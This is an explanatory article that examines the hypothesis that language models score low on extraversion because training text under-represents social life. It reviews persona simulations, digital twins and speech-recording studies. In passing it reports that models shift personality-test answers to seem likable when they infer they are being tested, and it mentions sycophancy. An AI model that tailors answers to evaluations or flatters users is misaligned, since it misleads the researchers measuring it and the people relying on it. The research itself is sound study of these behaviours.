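# Why language models may score low on extraversion: training text as an explanation

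## Extraversion, simulated personality and the corpus explanation

Extraversion is the personality trait on which outgoing, talkative and energetic people score high and quiet, reserved people score low. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, which researchers now also give to large language models. Some studies find that models score lower than people, while others do not. The corpus explanation is the hypothesis that models score low because their training text under-represents social behaviour. People may not write much about the dinners, phone calls and idle chat that fill a sociable life, and the people who write most may not be the most sociable.

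### The trait and its parts

The Big Five is the standard way to describe personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee, 2025) briefly defines open people as intellectual and insightful, conscientious people as self-disciplined and organised, extraverted people as sociable, assertive and playful, agreeable people as friendly and cooperative, and neurotic people as insecure and anxious. Each trait is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

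Psychologists often divide extraversion into three narrower facets, which are sociability (seeking and enjoying company), assertiveness (speaking up and taking the lead) and energy (activity and enthusiasm). They treat these as one trait because people who are high on one tend to be high on the others. But a person can be high on one facet and low on another, like a barrister who dominates a courtroom and spends every weekend alone.

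Assertiveness and sociability can also vary separately in text. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), a study of how training text shapes model personality, starts from two hypotheses that make opposite predictions about extraversion. The first is that technical documentation and mathematical proofs contain many imperatives, so a model that learns from them should write direct, assertive prose, which personality classifiers score as high extraversion. The second is that scientific and legal texts are impersonal, with few first- and second-person references, so a model that learns from them should score lower on "social" extraversion. If both hypotheses are right, a corpus heavy in manuals and papers could raise the assertiveness part of the extraversion score while lowering the sociability part, and the total would hide the loss of sociability that the corpus explanation predicts.

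Readers easily confuse agreeableness with extraversion because both are social. Sociability, which is part of extraversion, is how much company a person wants, while agreeableness is how kindly and cooperatively they behave in it. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises research showing that extraverts use more social and positive-emotion words, and agreeable people use more communal and affectionate ones. A chatbot that thanks the user, sympathises and offers further help is showing agreeableness, which doesn't imply sociability.

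In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent characters to fit 826 completed questionnaires and then answer the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item test, as those characters. GPT-4o's characters averaged 4.56 out of 5 on agreeableness but 2.81 on extraversion. Across characters, though, the two traits were sometimes strongly correlated. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's characters, extraversion on the original questionnaire correlated 0.86 with agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.5's. Some models may partly merge the two traits when they portray people, so a model's warmth could affect its extraversion score.

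### From answers to a score

A typical extraversion scale appears in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026). It has ten statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Five describe outgoing behaviour and five describe quiet behaviour. "Am the life of the party" is an ordinary item, and the answer is the score. "Don't talk a lot" is a reverse-scored item: agreement with it indicates low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 2 to the first and 4 to the second gets 2 and 6 − 4 = 2, an average of 2.0. Without the reversal the average would be 3.0, and a quiet person would look middling. For a scale of *n* items with answers *x*, the trait score is

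E = (sum of *x* over ordinary items + sum of (6 − *x*) over reversed items) / *n*.

Reverse scoring also protects the scale against respondents who agree with everything, since anyone who gives the same answer to all ten items averages exactly 3, whatever the answer is. A score near the midpoint is therefore ambiguous. On the Big Five Inventory, Li and colleagues recorded 3.0 for Llama-3-8B on extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and 3.1 on openness. Such a flat profile may mean only that the model kept choosing the middle option.

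Researchers get answers from models in several ways. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, put each statement and its rating scale into a separate prompt, compared the probabilities the model gave to the continuations "1" to "5", and took the most likely. Because each item stood alone, earlier answers could not influence later ones. Other researchers let the model write its answer, run a classifier over its ordinary prose, or offer it a choice between actions. One extraversion item in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) describes an invitation to an exclusive show on the night before a crucial project deadline. Two of the four replies favour the show, and the other two put the project first, though one of these allows a brief appearance. Choosing the project might reflect dutifulness as much as dislike of company.

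Li and colleagues point out that a statement about parties makes no literal sense for a system that does not attend them. "Simulated personality" here therefore means only the trait profile that researchers derive from a model's answers, text or choices, and does not imply that the model has a personality.

### How a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and preference tuning, in which it learns to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer. Chatbot users almost always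 interact with post-trained models, and most work on simulating people uses them too.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its corpus. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next utterance, and *z* the hidden state of the speaker, meaning personality, mood, beliefs and goals. Then

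p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) p(*z* | *c*) d*z*.

One can read this as first drawing a plausible speaker given the conversation, then drawing something that such a speaker would say. When the conversation gives few clues about the speaker, many speakers remain plausible, and the make-up of the corpus determines which of them are common. Kang and colleagues argue that training brings the model's distribution close to that of the corpus, which is in turn close to that of human speech if the corpus is representative. The corpus explanation holds that the corpus does not represent sociable people and sociable behaviour accurately. Post-training complicates this explanation because it gives the model one consistent voice, and in Kang and colleagues' account the personality part of *z* then hardly depends on the conversation.

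### Three meanings of simulated personality

A model's default score is its trait score when nobody has assigned it a character. Li and colleagues tested the post-trained version of Llama-3-70B on the Big Five Inventory and found a default extraversion score of 3.3 out of 5.

A persona prompt, which tells the model what person or character to answer as, changes the score. The same model scored 5.0 when told to be highly extraverted and 1.4 when told to be the opposite. Its corpus must therefore have contained some extraverts, and any shortage of them must lower the score by making the model less likely to answer as a sociable character when the prompt doesn't specify a character. However, Li and colleagues warn that persona prompts often borrow wording from the questionnaires used to score the results, so the 5.0 is weaker evidence than it seems.

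The third meaning is a copy of a real person or population, which researchers judge by how well it matches the original. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that built 1,052 simulated individuals, each from the transcript of an interview with a real person. Copies of whole populations usually start from much less information. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the ages and sexes of 826 students. They had it write a description of each as a student at a Spanish university, then answer a questionnaire as each of them. The extraversion scale had six yes-or-no questions and was scored from 0 to 6.

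In Spanish, the real students averaged 4.56 and the simulated ones 2.21. GPT-4o with no character averaged 3.60, so most of the shortfall appeared only when the model was playing students. Scores varied widely among the characters it had invented. The business and management students averaged 4.99 and the arts and design students 0.69. A simulated population can evidently score low because of stereotypes about the people in it. Those stereotypes may also come from the corpus, but they would come from its descriptions of artists and engineers, not from how rarely people record parties.

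### The explanation as five claims

In its full form the corpus explanation is a chain of five claims, all of which must hold.

1. People write down sociable behaviour less often than other behaviour, relative to how often each occurs. This would be a case of reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.
2. The people who write most of the text are less extraverted than average.
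3. The collection and filtering of text for training do not correct the imbalance.
4. The model learns the imbalance in pretraining, so that the base model's output leans towards the unsociable.
5. That lean survives post-training and shows in the extraversion score.

What people write about is a separate matter from who writes. A shy novelist may write about parties, and a sociable accountant may publish only tax advice. A weaker version of the explanation could drop one of the two claims about writing if the other imbalance were large enough, but it would still need the claims about collection, learning and survival. Even if each step is plausible, the full explanation may be unlikely. A reader who gave each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole chain about 33 per cent.

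The link between the corpus and the score is also indirect. A questionnaire item is a piece of self-description, and a base model predicts how its writer would continue. That prediction may depend more on dating profiles, job applications and forum introductions, where people have reasons to sound outgoing, than on how many dinners went unrecorded. For unrecorded dinners to lower the score, the model would have to apply what it learned from accounts of daily life to statements such as "I am the life of the party".

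Three other explanations don't depend on a gap in the corpus. Post-training may lower the score by replacing many human voices with one restrained assistant. The test may lower it through the prompt, the scoring or a biased classifier. But social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, pushes models towards higher extraversion, as the researcher Salecha explains in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*. Finally, models may not really score lower than people. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo answered as Italian university students, and the simulated students scored higher on extraversion than the real ones.

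### Who has proposed it

No single author argues for the full chain, and no published study appears to have tested all of it. Several groups make a general complaint about training text, and the discussion sections of personality studies contain scattered related remarks.

Anthis and colleagues give the clearest general statement of the corpus explanation. They write that internet text reflects what people say online "rather than what humans do in the real world", and they extend the concern to published books and to the experimental data that researchers use for fine-tuning. They make this point when discussing "alienness", their word for matching human behaviour on the surface through non-human mechanisms. Their evidence comes from Big Five studies, in which models reproduce broad results but fail on individual items, and their traits correlate with one another far more strongly than people's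 do. They do not argue that extraversion in particular should come out low. Kang and colleagues reject even the general explanation, and attribute alienness, lack of diversity, bias and sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please the user) to post-training.

Other papers make similar complaints. *HumanLLM* (2026) says that general-purpose corpora rarely capture the intricacies of real human behaviour, which resembles the claim about what goes unwritten. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025) says that internet data over-represents digitally literate people, which is closer to the claim about writers. However, digital literacy is not the same as introversion, and a link between them would need separate evidence.

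*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared group chats from eight models with human conversations and found the simulated ones too polite, uniform and coherent. It then counted occupational terms in Google Books, as a stand-in for training corpora, and examined two datasets used for preference tuning. The books over-represented prestigious roles, and the preference data favoured positive and repetitive replies, so the study attributes the differences to both pretraining and preference tuning. An equivalent study of extraversion would count mentions of social activities in a corpus and compare the counts with records of how people spend their time.

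Papers that report low extraversion scores seldom trace them to training text. Amidei and colleagues mention training data once, along with guardrails and model architecture, as a possible influence on small deviations between the personalities they gave the model and the ones they measured. Ferreira and colleagues found a much larger gap between real and simulated Spanish students, but they do not attribute it to training text in their discussion.

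The most explicit attribution of low extraversion scores to training text concerns the classifier that assigned the scores, rather than the language model being tested. Jayakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini two persona prompts, one introverted and one extraverted, and had each character answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". A personality classifier rated both as highly introverted. The researchers traced this to the classifier's training data, a set of Reddit comments from 7,134 introverts and only 1,920 extraverts. A second judge, Google's Gemini, also leaned towards "introvert", but they could only guess that the cause was similar. Like the corpus explanation, their account attributes low extraversion scores to a shortage of extraverts in training text, but it locates the skew in the measuring instrument. It also doesn't fully explain why the classifier rated the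 extraverted character lower on extraversion than the introverted one, since a general lean towards introversion would not by itself reverse their order.

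## How models' extraversion and social behaviour compare with people's

Language models score below people on extraversion in some studies but not in others. The largest reported shortfall came when GPT-4o answered as invented Spanish students, but a similar experiment with Italian students found the opposite. When recent models answer without being assigned a character, or write comments for Reddit, their extraversion is usually close to the human average. Whether a score counts as low depends on the group of people it is compared with, which can matter as much as the choice of model.

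### Spanish and Italian students

The human benchmark in the Spanish comparison is a 2021 study of 826 university students, 655 of them women, with an average age of about 19. They answered the abbreviated Eysenck questionnaire, whose extraversion questions include "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" These students averaged 4.56 on extraversion, while the students that Ferreira and colleagues simulated with GPT-4o averaged 2.21. The human scores had a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread around the average) of 1.83, so the simulated students scored 1.28 SDs lower, a very large gap for a personality trait. The simulated students averaged between 2.26 and 3.25 in English, Slovak, Portuguese, Hebrew and Turkish, but the human benchmark was only in Spanish.

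The scores of GPT-4o's simulated students were also more spread out than the real ones, with an SD of 2.67. The highest possible SD for a group averaging 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 6 is about 2.89, which would require everyone to score either 0 or 6. Since the simulated SD was close to that maximum, most of the simulated students must have answered nearly all the questions like an extravert or nearly all like an introvert. The average was low more because strong introverts outnumbered strong extraverts than because everyone was slightly introverted.

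Half of the students GPT-4o invented were studying either science, technology, engineering and mathematics (245 students, averaging 1.45) or health and life sciences (169 students, averaging 1.24). If both groups had averaged 3.24, like the humanities and social science students, the overall average would have been 3.15, closing about 40 per cent of the gap with the real average. Stereotypes about scientists and nurses could explain a good part of the shortfall, but the humanities and social science students also scored well below the real average.

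Amidei and colleagues later obtained low extraversion scores from five models, but their result does not independently confirm the shortfall. The models built their characters from GPT-4o's own answers to the questionnaire in English, which averaged 2.26. When the characters retook the questionnaire, they averaged between 2.16 and 2.55, as expected if the models followed the instructions. The study also had no new human sample.

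One result in their data weakens the case for a shortfall. GPT-4o's original simulated students, who looked very introverted on the Eysenck questionnaire, averaged 3.23 out of 5 for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory, close to a published human norm of 3.18. The characters that the five models built from the Eysenck answers scored lower on the Big Five Inventory, between 2.78 and 2.93, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SDs below the norm.

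Carpi and De Vincenzo compared GPT-4 Turbo with 111 Italian university students, mostly women, with an average age of 24.6. They produced two simulated samples of 150. For one, they repeatedly told the model to answer as an Italian university student. For the other, they specified an individual's age, sex or gender, area of study, housing and employment. Both samples averaged higher than the real students on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and lower on conscientiousness. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, written by a GPT model, so it measured extraversion much less thoroughly than a standard test would.

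The two experiments differ in model, questionnaire, human sample and how they introduced the characters, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. GPT-4o wrote biographies of the Spanish students before the test began and could have made the characters introverted then, whereas GPT-4 Turbo received at most a list of facts. Nobody appears to have run the same model on the same test both with and without the biographies.

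### Models answering without a character

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, published in June 2026, compares models' default scores with a human norm. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each took the Big Five Inventory 20 times. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.78 on extraversion, GPT-4o 3.15 and GPT-5 3.10. The human mean was 3.18, with an SD of 0.90. GPT-3.5 was about two-thirds of an SD above the human mean, and the two later models were less than a tenth of an SD below it.

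GPT-5 scored about average on extraversion but differed more from people on the other four traits. It scored 0.85 SDs above people on agreeableness, 1.08 above on openness and 1.56 above on conscientiousness, and 1.06 below on neuroticism. Most people consider all four differences desirable, so the model's average extraversion could be called a relative shortfall. According to the research abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, social desirability bias appears when models infer that they are being tested, and this bias may have raised GPT-5's extraversion score of 3.10 somewhat. But people may value extraversion less in an assistant than they value diligence and calm, in which case an average score needs no special explanation.

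On the Spanish Eysenck questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 3.60 with no character to play, about half an SD below the real students. It came closer to people on the Big Five Inventory, more because the human groups differed than because its own score changed. As a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible scores, GPT-4o reached 60 per cent on the Eysenck scale, compared with 76 per cent for the Spanish students, and 54 per cent on the Big Five Inventory, compared with 55 per cent for the norm group. GPT-4o scored fairly near the middle of both scales and looks introverted only in comparison with the Spanish students, a sociable group of nineteen-year-olds.

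The ranking of models was more consistent. GPT-3.5 scored 5.24 on the Spanish Eysenck questionnaire, above the real students, and was the most extraverted model on both tests. GPT-4 Turbo, which simulated unusually extraverted Italian students, averaged only 3.16 when it wasn't given a character to play. A general shortage of sociable text can't easily explain why one model scores above people and another from the same developer scores below them, though the models' training text may have differed.

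Ferreira and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At their default temperature of 1, GPT-4o's scores had an SD of 2.41 over 100 runs, a wider spread than among 826 real students. At temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer, its average fell to 0.26 out of 6. GPT-4o's most probable answers were therefore those of an extreme introvert, while random sampling produced a mixture of introverts and extraverts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo showed no such drop. A model's default score depends partly on the settings, and reporting only the average, as is usual, can hide that a model alternates between two opposite profiles.

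Comparing chatbots with one another cannot show whether they are less extraverted than people. Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, gave a Big Five test and the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales to four chatbots available in April 2024. The Jungian test assigns each respondent a type that begins with E for extraverted or I for introverted. ChatGPT-3.5 most often came out as extraverted, while Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok leaned towards introverted types. But the letter doesn't show how close a chatbot was to the dividing line between the two, or how many people would get the same letter.

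### Comments on Reddit

Rating a model's ordinary writing avoids the oddity of asking it about parties. In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) collected open-ended questions from 175 Reddit communities, along with users' answers of 100 to 300 words. They then asked six models to answer a subset of the questions as several different social media users would. A classifier trained on Reddit text rated every comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to show a high level of each personality trait.

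The 11,678 comments by Reddit users averaged 0.491 for extraversion. The models, each tested at two temperature settings, had averages from 0.480 (GPT-4.1 mini) to 0.497 (Mixtral 8x22B). These differ from the human average by −0.14 to +0.08 standard deviations (SDs) of the human scores. Some of the differences are statistically significant, since even trivial ones can be with thousands of comments, but none is large enough to call a shortfall. The models differed from the Reddit users much more on agreeableness, where they all scored higher, by 0.32 to 1.67 SDs. Most also scored lower on neuroticism, though Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher.

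This result is evidence against a gap between models and Reddit users, but not necessarily against one between models and people in general. If Reddit users are less extraverted than the general population, a model that imitated them perfectly would be less extraverted by the same amount, as the corpus explanation predicts. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit does not represent the wider population. Their classifier was also trained on Reddit, so it may be better at distinguishing quiet Reddit users from lively ones than at recognising how someone who never posts would sound.

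The prompt limits the comparison too. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich told the models to write comments that "differ from each other and be diverse", which may explain why the models' extraversion scores were slightly more spread out than people's (SDs of 0.086 to 0.096, against 0.079). The researchers suggest a different explanation, that training data contains a broader range of personalities than Reddit does.

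### Low averages and narrow spreads

A simulated population can differ from a real one in its average, its spread or both. If *M* is the average score and *S* the standard deviation, two numbers describe the difference:

average gap = (*M*(model) − *M*(human)) / *S*(human)

spread ratio = *S*(model) / *S*(human).

A negative average gap in extraversion means the simulated people are less extraverted on average than real people, and a spread ratio below 1 means they are too alike. The Spanish students simulated by GPT-4o had an average gap of −1.28 and a spread ratio of 1.46, so they were too introverted and too varied. The Italian students simulated by GPT-4 Turbo had a positive gap and a ratio below 1, so they were too extraverted and too alike.

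The random control in Amidei and colleagues' experiment shows how independent the average score and the SD are. They generated 826 questionnaires by answering each question at random, with the same frequency of yes and no as in GPT-4o's English data. The average barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.23, but the SD fell from 2.79 to 1.20 because each random respondent gave a mix of sociable and unsociable answers, so most scored near the middle. The SD for real people falls between these two values, because their answers are consistent but not completely uniform. GPT-4o's extraversion answers were almost perfectly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) between 0.94 and 0.98 in all six languages.

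A narrow spread of extraversion scores means fewer very sociable people and fewer very quiet ones. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 3.18 and an SD of 0.90. About 18 per cent of people then score above 4. In a simulated population with the same average and half the spread, only about 3 per cent would. An observer looking only for sociable people might conclude that the model lacked them, and miss the equal shortage of very quiet people. The corpus explanation predicts a loss at the sociable end in particular, so a narrow spread does not support it unless the average is low as well.

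Digital twins, which are copies of particular people that a model builds from detailed information about them, often vary less than the people themselves. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on members of a US panel and on their twins. They built the twins with GPT-4.1 from each person's answers to about 500 questions, 279 of which concerned personality. The twins' answers were less spread out than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, which ranged from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. The averages differed by 0.35 SDs in one direction or the other. The detailed personal information made the twins more varied than generic characters based on demographics, but it did not bring their averages closer to the real population's.

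The outcomes in that study did not include extraversion scores, but *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins on two Big Five inventories, using recent models including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The twins matched people best when the model received either everything known about a person or just the answers most closely related to the Big Five. Their responses again varied less than people's and tended towards the average.

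Zhang and Ma then used a small human sample to estimate how far off the twins were on each question, and corrected every answer to that question by the same amount. This largely removed the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved the match between individual people and their twins. A constant correction can shift an average, but it can't restore the information about individual differences that is lost when the twins' scores are too narrowly spread. The study also found that many questions contributed differently to a trait in twins than in people, so equal extraversion scores may reflect different behaviour in a twin and a person.

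The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) also includes a model released in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Under the most accurate condition, its simulations of real people missed their extraversion scores by 0.668 points on average, compared with 0.718 for GPT-4o. These are mean absolute errors, so they don't show whether the simulations consistently scored too low on extraversion or erred in both directions.

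In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write 600 characters from basic facts in a census dataset, such as age and occupation. The characters answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers compared their averages at each age with those of real people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were far too high and neuroticism far too low. Extraversion fell much more steeply with age than it does in people. A single average for extraversion would miss this error, because it could be roughly correct even if the old characters were far too withdrawn.

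For each trait, the study also measured the distance between the simulated and human age curves. Extraversion had the smallest distance of the five, 21.05, compared with 37.92 for conscientiousness. The researchers then tried to make the characters more realistic. Telling the model not to appear perfect or overly positive raised the extraversion distance to 24.39, and asking it to write each character as a novelist would raised it to 30.80, even though the other four traits together moved closer to the human curves. Bai and colleagues say that the novelistic method corrected the steep decline with age. The larger distance suggests that the overall level of extraversion also moved away from the human level, but it can't be used to tell whether that level rose or fell. Characters from published fiction were closest to the human curve, with an extraversion distance of 13.77.

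### Reactions to social scenes

Questionnaires ask what someone is usually like. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, instead described five short scenes to 200 volunteers and 200 model-driven agents and asked for their reactions. In one, a close friend has thrown a party and invited everyone in the group except the respondent. In another, the leader of a school project dismisses the respondent's suggestions. The others involve a borrowed item, a stolen seat in a cafeteria and a false rumour.

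After each scene, people and agents answered 13 questions on a five-point scale. The questions follow social information processing, a psychological theory in which a person reacts to a social situation in stages, by noticing cues, interpreting them, forming a goal, thinking of possible responses and evaluating those responses. One question asks whether the respondent needs more information to understand what happened. Others ask how rejected, disrespected or angry the respondent would feel, whether they would want revenge or want to get along with the other person, and whether they would forgive that person after an apology.

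The agents' answers covered a narrower range than people's. When asked whether they needed more information, people used the whole scale and formed several distinct clusters, while the agents stayed near the middle. The agents also gave fewer extreme answers on most other questions. Digital twins show the same kind of narrow spread, and here it appeared in reactions to events as well as in self-descriptions.

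Most correlations between the agents' answers in the 13 categories also exceeded 0.6 in size, and the one between threatening the other person and trying to hurt them reached 0.86. People's answers were only loosely related, apart from natural pairs such as anger and aggression. A person can be furious about the missing invitation and still want to keep the friend. The agents' answers all seemed to reflect one general attitude to the situation, much as GPT-4o's Spanish students answered the Eysenck questions almost uniformly.

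Despite its title, the study did not measure extraversion. None of its questions is about enjoying company, talking a lot or having much energy. The closest are two about dominance, which touch on assertiveness, but they concern threats and being in charge after an insult. Most of the others are nearer to agreeableness. Zhang and colleagues use "introvert" to mean that models interpret subtle social cues less well than people do, whereas in psychology an introvert may interpret them perfectly well and still prefer to avoid company. The study therefore does not support the claim that models score low on extraversion, though it is evidence that their social reactions are less varied and less flexible than people's.

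Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a training process that lacks personalised emotional processing. They narrowed the difference without changing the model's training data by prompting the agents to work through the cues, goals and likely consequences before responding, and by giving them a memory for social norms and past interactions. On the scene questions, the agents' averages, spreads and extremes all moved closer to those of a comparison group of 100 people. For one question, they report that the match in spread improved by 51 per cent.

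They also tested the agents on simulated versions of three real Reddit discussions. With better prompting, agreement with the real users' stances, measured by an F1 score on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.626 to 0.745, and agreement on emotion rose from 0.613 to 0.697. The gap in average attitude between simulated and real users roughly halved, from 0.108 to 0.052, but the gap in diversity of attitudes hardly changed, from 0.087 to 0.082. Zhang and Ma found the same pattern when they corrected digital twins, fixing much of the error in the average but little of the error in the spread.

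Prompting and memory alone produced these gains, so the model must already have learned a good deal about hurt feelings, grudges and forgiveness from text. Similarly, persona prompts were enough to make Llama-3-70B answer as an extravert. Any shortage in the training text would therefore have to affect a model's default behaviour rather than its abilities.

### Extraversion, agreeableness and sociality

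In these studies, models differ from people most consistently in their higher agreeableness, even when their extraversion is average or low. In everyday speech, "sociality" covers both traits, so whether low extraversion means low sociality depends on which trait is meant.

There is a good case that models are sociable. Many of their Reddit comments opened with phrases such as "I'm so glad you shared this", and a person who regularly wrote like that would hardly seem unsociable. If sociality means being pleasant, attentive and cooperative, models have more of it than the Reddit users they were compared with, and the corpus explanation would be explaining a lack of sociality that models don't have.

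The opposing argument depends on the difference between agreeableness and sociability. In nearly every comparison, someone else starts the exchange, whether through a Reddit post, a questionnaire or a scene. The model can then show how it treats people, but not whether it would have approached them, which is largely what sociability concerns. A model could therefore fall short in sociability, and its high agreeableness would neither make up for the shortfall nor prove it.

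Separate scores for sociability, assertiveness and energy would resolve much of this, but most comparisons with people give only a total for extraversion. Ferreira and colleagues say the Eysenck scale measures how outward and socially engaged someone is, which is closer to sociability than to the broader Big Five trait. GPT-4o also scored furthest below people on this test, which would fit a model with ordinary assertiveness and energy but low sociability. However, the human groups also differed between tests, and results from one model on one six-question scale are not enough to establish the pattern.

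The evidence therefore supports only narrow conclusions. Some simulated populations score low on extraversion, recent models without a character score about average on the Big Five Inventory, and models often give unusually agreeable answers in both questionnaires and free text. The table below shows the average gap between models and people on each trait, in human SDs, with a plus sign where the models scored higher. Where a study does not provide the figures needed to calculate the gap, the table gives its direction in words. A dash means that the study did not measure the trait or gives no clear result for it.

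| Trait | Ferreira and colleagues: GPT-4o as Spanish students | Carpi and De Vincenzo: GPT-4 Turbo as Italian students | *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*: GPT-5, no character | Sotto Porat and Rabinovich: six models on Reddit questions | Bai and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3's invented population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −1.28 | higher | −0.09 | −0.14 to +0.08 | falls too steeply with age |
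| Agreeableness | – | higher | +0.85 | +0.32 to +1.67 | much higher |
| Conscientiousness | – | lower | +1.56 | – | much higher |
| Neuroticism | +0.41 | – | −1.06 | −1.08 to +0.08 | much lower |
| Openness | – | higher | +1.08 | +0.25 to +0.97 | falls too steeply with age |
| Spread of extraversion scores | wider than people's | narrower | – | slightly wider | – |

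## How much social life is written down

The corpus explanation starts from the claim that people under-report sociable behaviour in writing. Most conversation goes unrecorded, but so does most time spent alone, so the claim is true only if an hour in company leads to less public text than an hour alone. The evidence for that is weak. People seem to write little about everyday chat but a lot about parties, quarrels and weddings.

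### A day's talk and a training corpus

Psychologists estimate how much people talk with the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device that participants wear during the day. It typically records for 30 seconds about every 12 minutes, and the wearer can't tell when. Researchers then transcribe the wearer's words and use the count to estimate a daily total. Someone who spoke 3,200 words across 400 half-minute recordings averaged 8 words per recording, or 960 words an hour and 16,320 over 17 waking hours.

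*Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007) applied this method to 396 students and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 newer samples with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 and found a lower average of 12,792. Individuals ranged from 62 words a day to 124,134. The top figure would require about 120 words a minute for every waking minute, so it is probably partly a result of scaling up from short recordings, which averaged less than three hours per participant.

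The world has about 8.2 billion people. If they all talk as much as Tidwell and colleagues' participants, the daily total is

8.2 × 10⁹ people × 12,792 words ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ words,

or about 105 trillion. For comparison, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, which humanity speaks in about six hours. The estimate is rough, because the recordings come from only four countries and exclude young children, and the number of tokens per word varies between languages. But even a corpus ten times as large would hold less than three days' talk.

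Very little of this talk becomes public text, even when someone records it. Tidwell and colleagues published their word counts but withheld the recordings and transcripts to protect participants' privacy. Shared activities such as a walk or a card game may involve few words.

Private messages leave a written record, and they may be replacing some talk. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, found that each year people spoke roughly 300 fewer words a day. Interviewed by Rajalakshmi (2026) for *Are we talking less?*, Mehl put the yearly drop in daily words at 338 between 2005 and 2019, and at 452 among people under 25. He thinks typed messages may have made up the difference in total words. However, most of those messages aren't published, so a conversation that moves from speech to a messaging app is still missing from the public web.

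The gap in volume doesn't show that corpora are biased against social life. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen people can describe a country of millions, and a small sample of human activity could be equally representative. The gap shows only how much room there is for selection. The direction of any bias depends on which moments people choose to write about and whose words are missing.

### What extraverts' recorded days show

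If extraverts talk much more than other people, text that leaves out speech disproportionately leaves out their words. Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker (2006), in *Personality in its natural habitat*, had 96 students wear the recorder for two days and found that the more extraverted ones spent less time alone. Tackman, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited*, repeated the study with 462 adults from four samples. Three of the four original findings on extraversion held up, compared with eight of twenty across all five traits.

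In the larger study, more extraverted people tended to speak more words (a correlation of 0.28), express more affection (0.22), spend more time talking (0.20), gossip more (0.19), spend more time on the phone (0.16) and laugh more (0.14). They also tended to spend more time around several people at once. These correlations are small to moderate. Extraversion accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in words spoken (0.28 squared), and time spent talking correlated almost as strongly with neuroticism (0.19) as with extraversion. The participants were also unusual. They included recently separated adults and the partners of cancer patients, and in most of the samples they wore the recorder only at weekends.

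Combining this correlation with Tidwell and colleagues' figures gives a rough idea of how much the loss of speech could matter. Their word counts had an SD of 9,154. A person one SD above average on extraversion would speak about 2,600 more words a day than the average person. Because extraverts contribute more words, the average extraversion of all speech, counted word by word, is higher than that of the average person by

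0.28 × 9,154 / 12,792 ≈ 0.20 SDs.

A model that learned from a perfect record of human talk would therefore be slightly more extraverted than people are. If it learned instead from equal amounts of writing by everyone, its extraversion would be average. So the absence of speech from training text cannot by itself make a model less extraverted than people. That would require a shortage of extraverted writers or of sociable behaviour in what people write.

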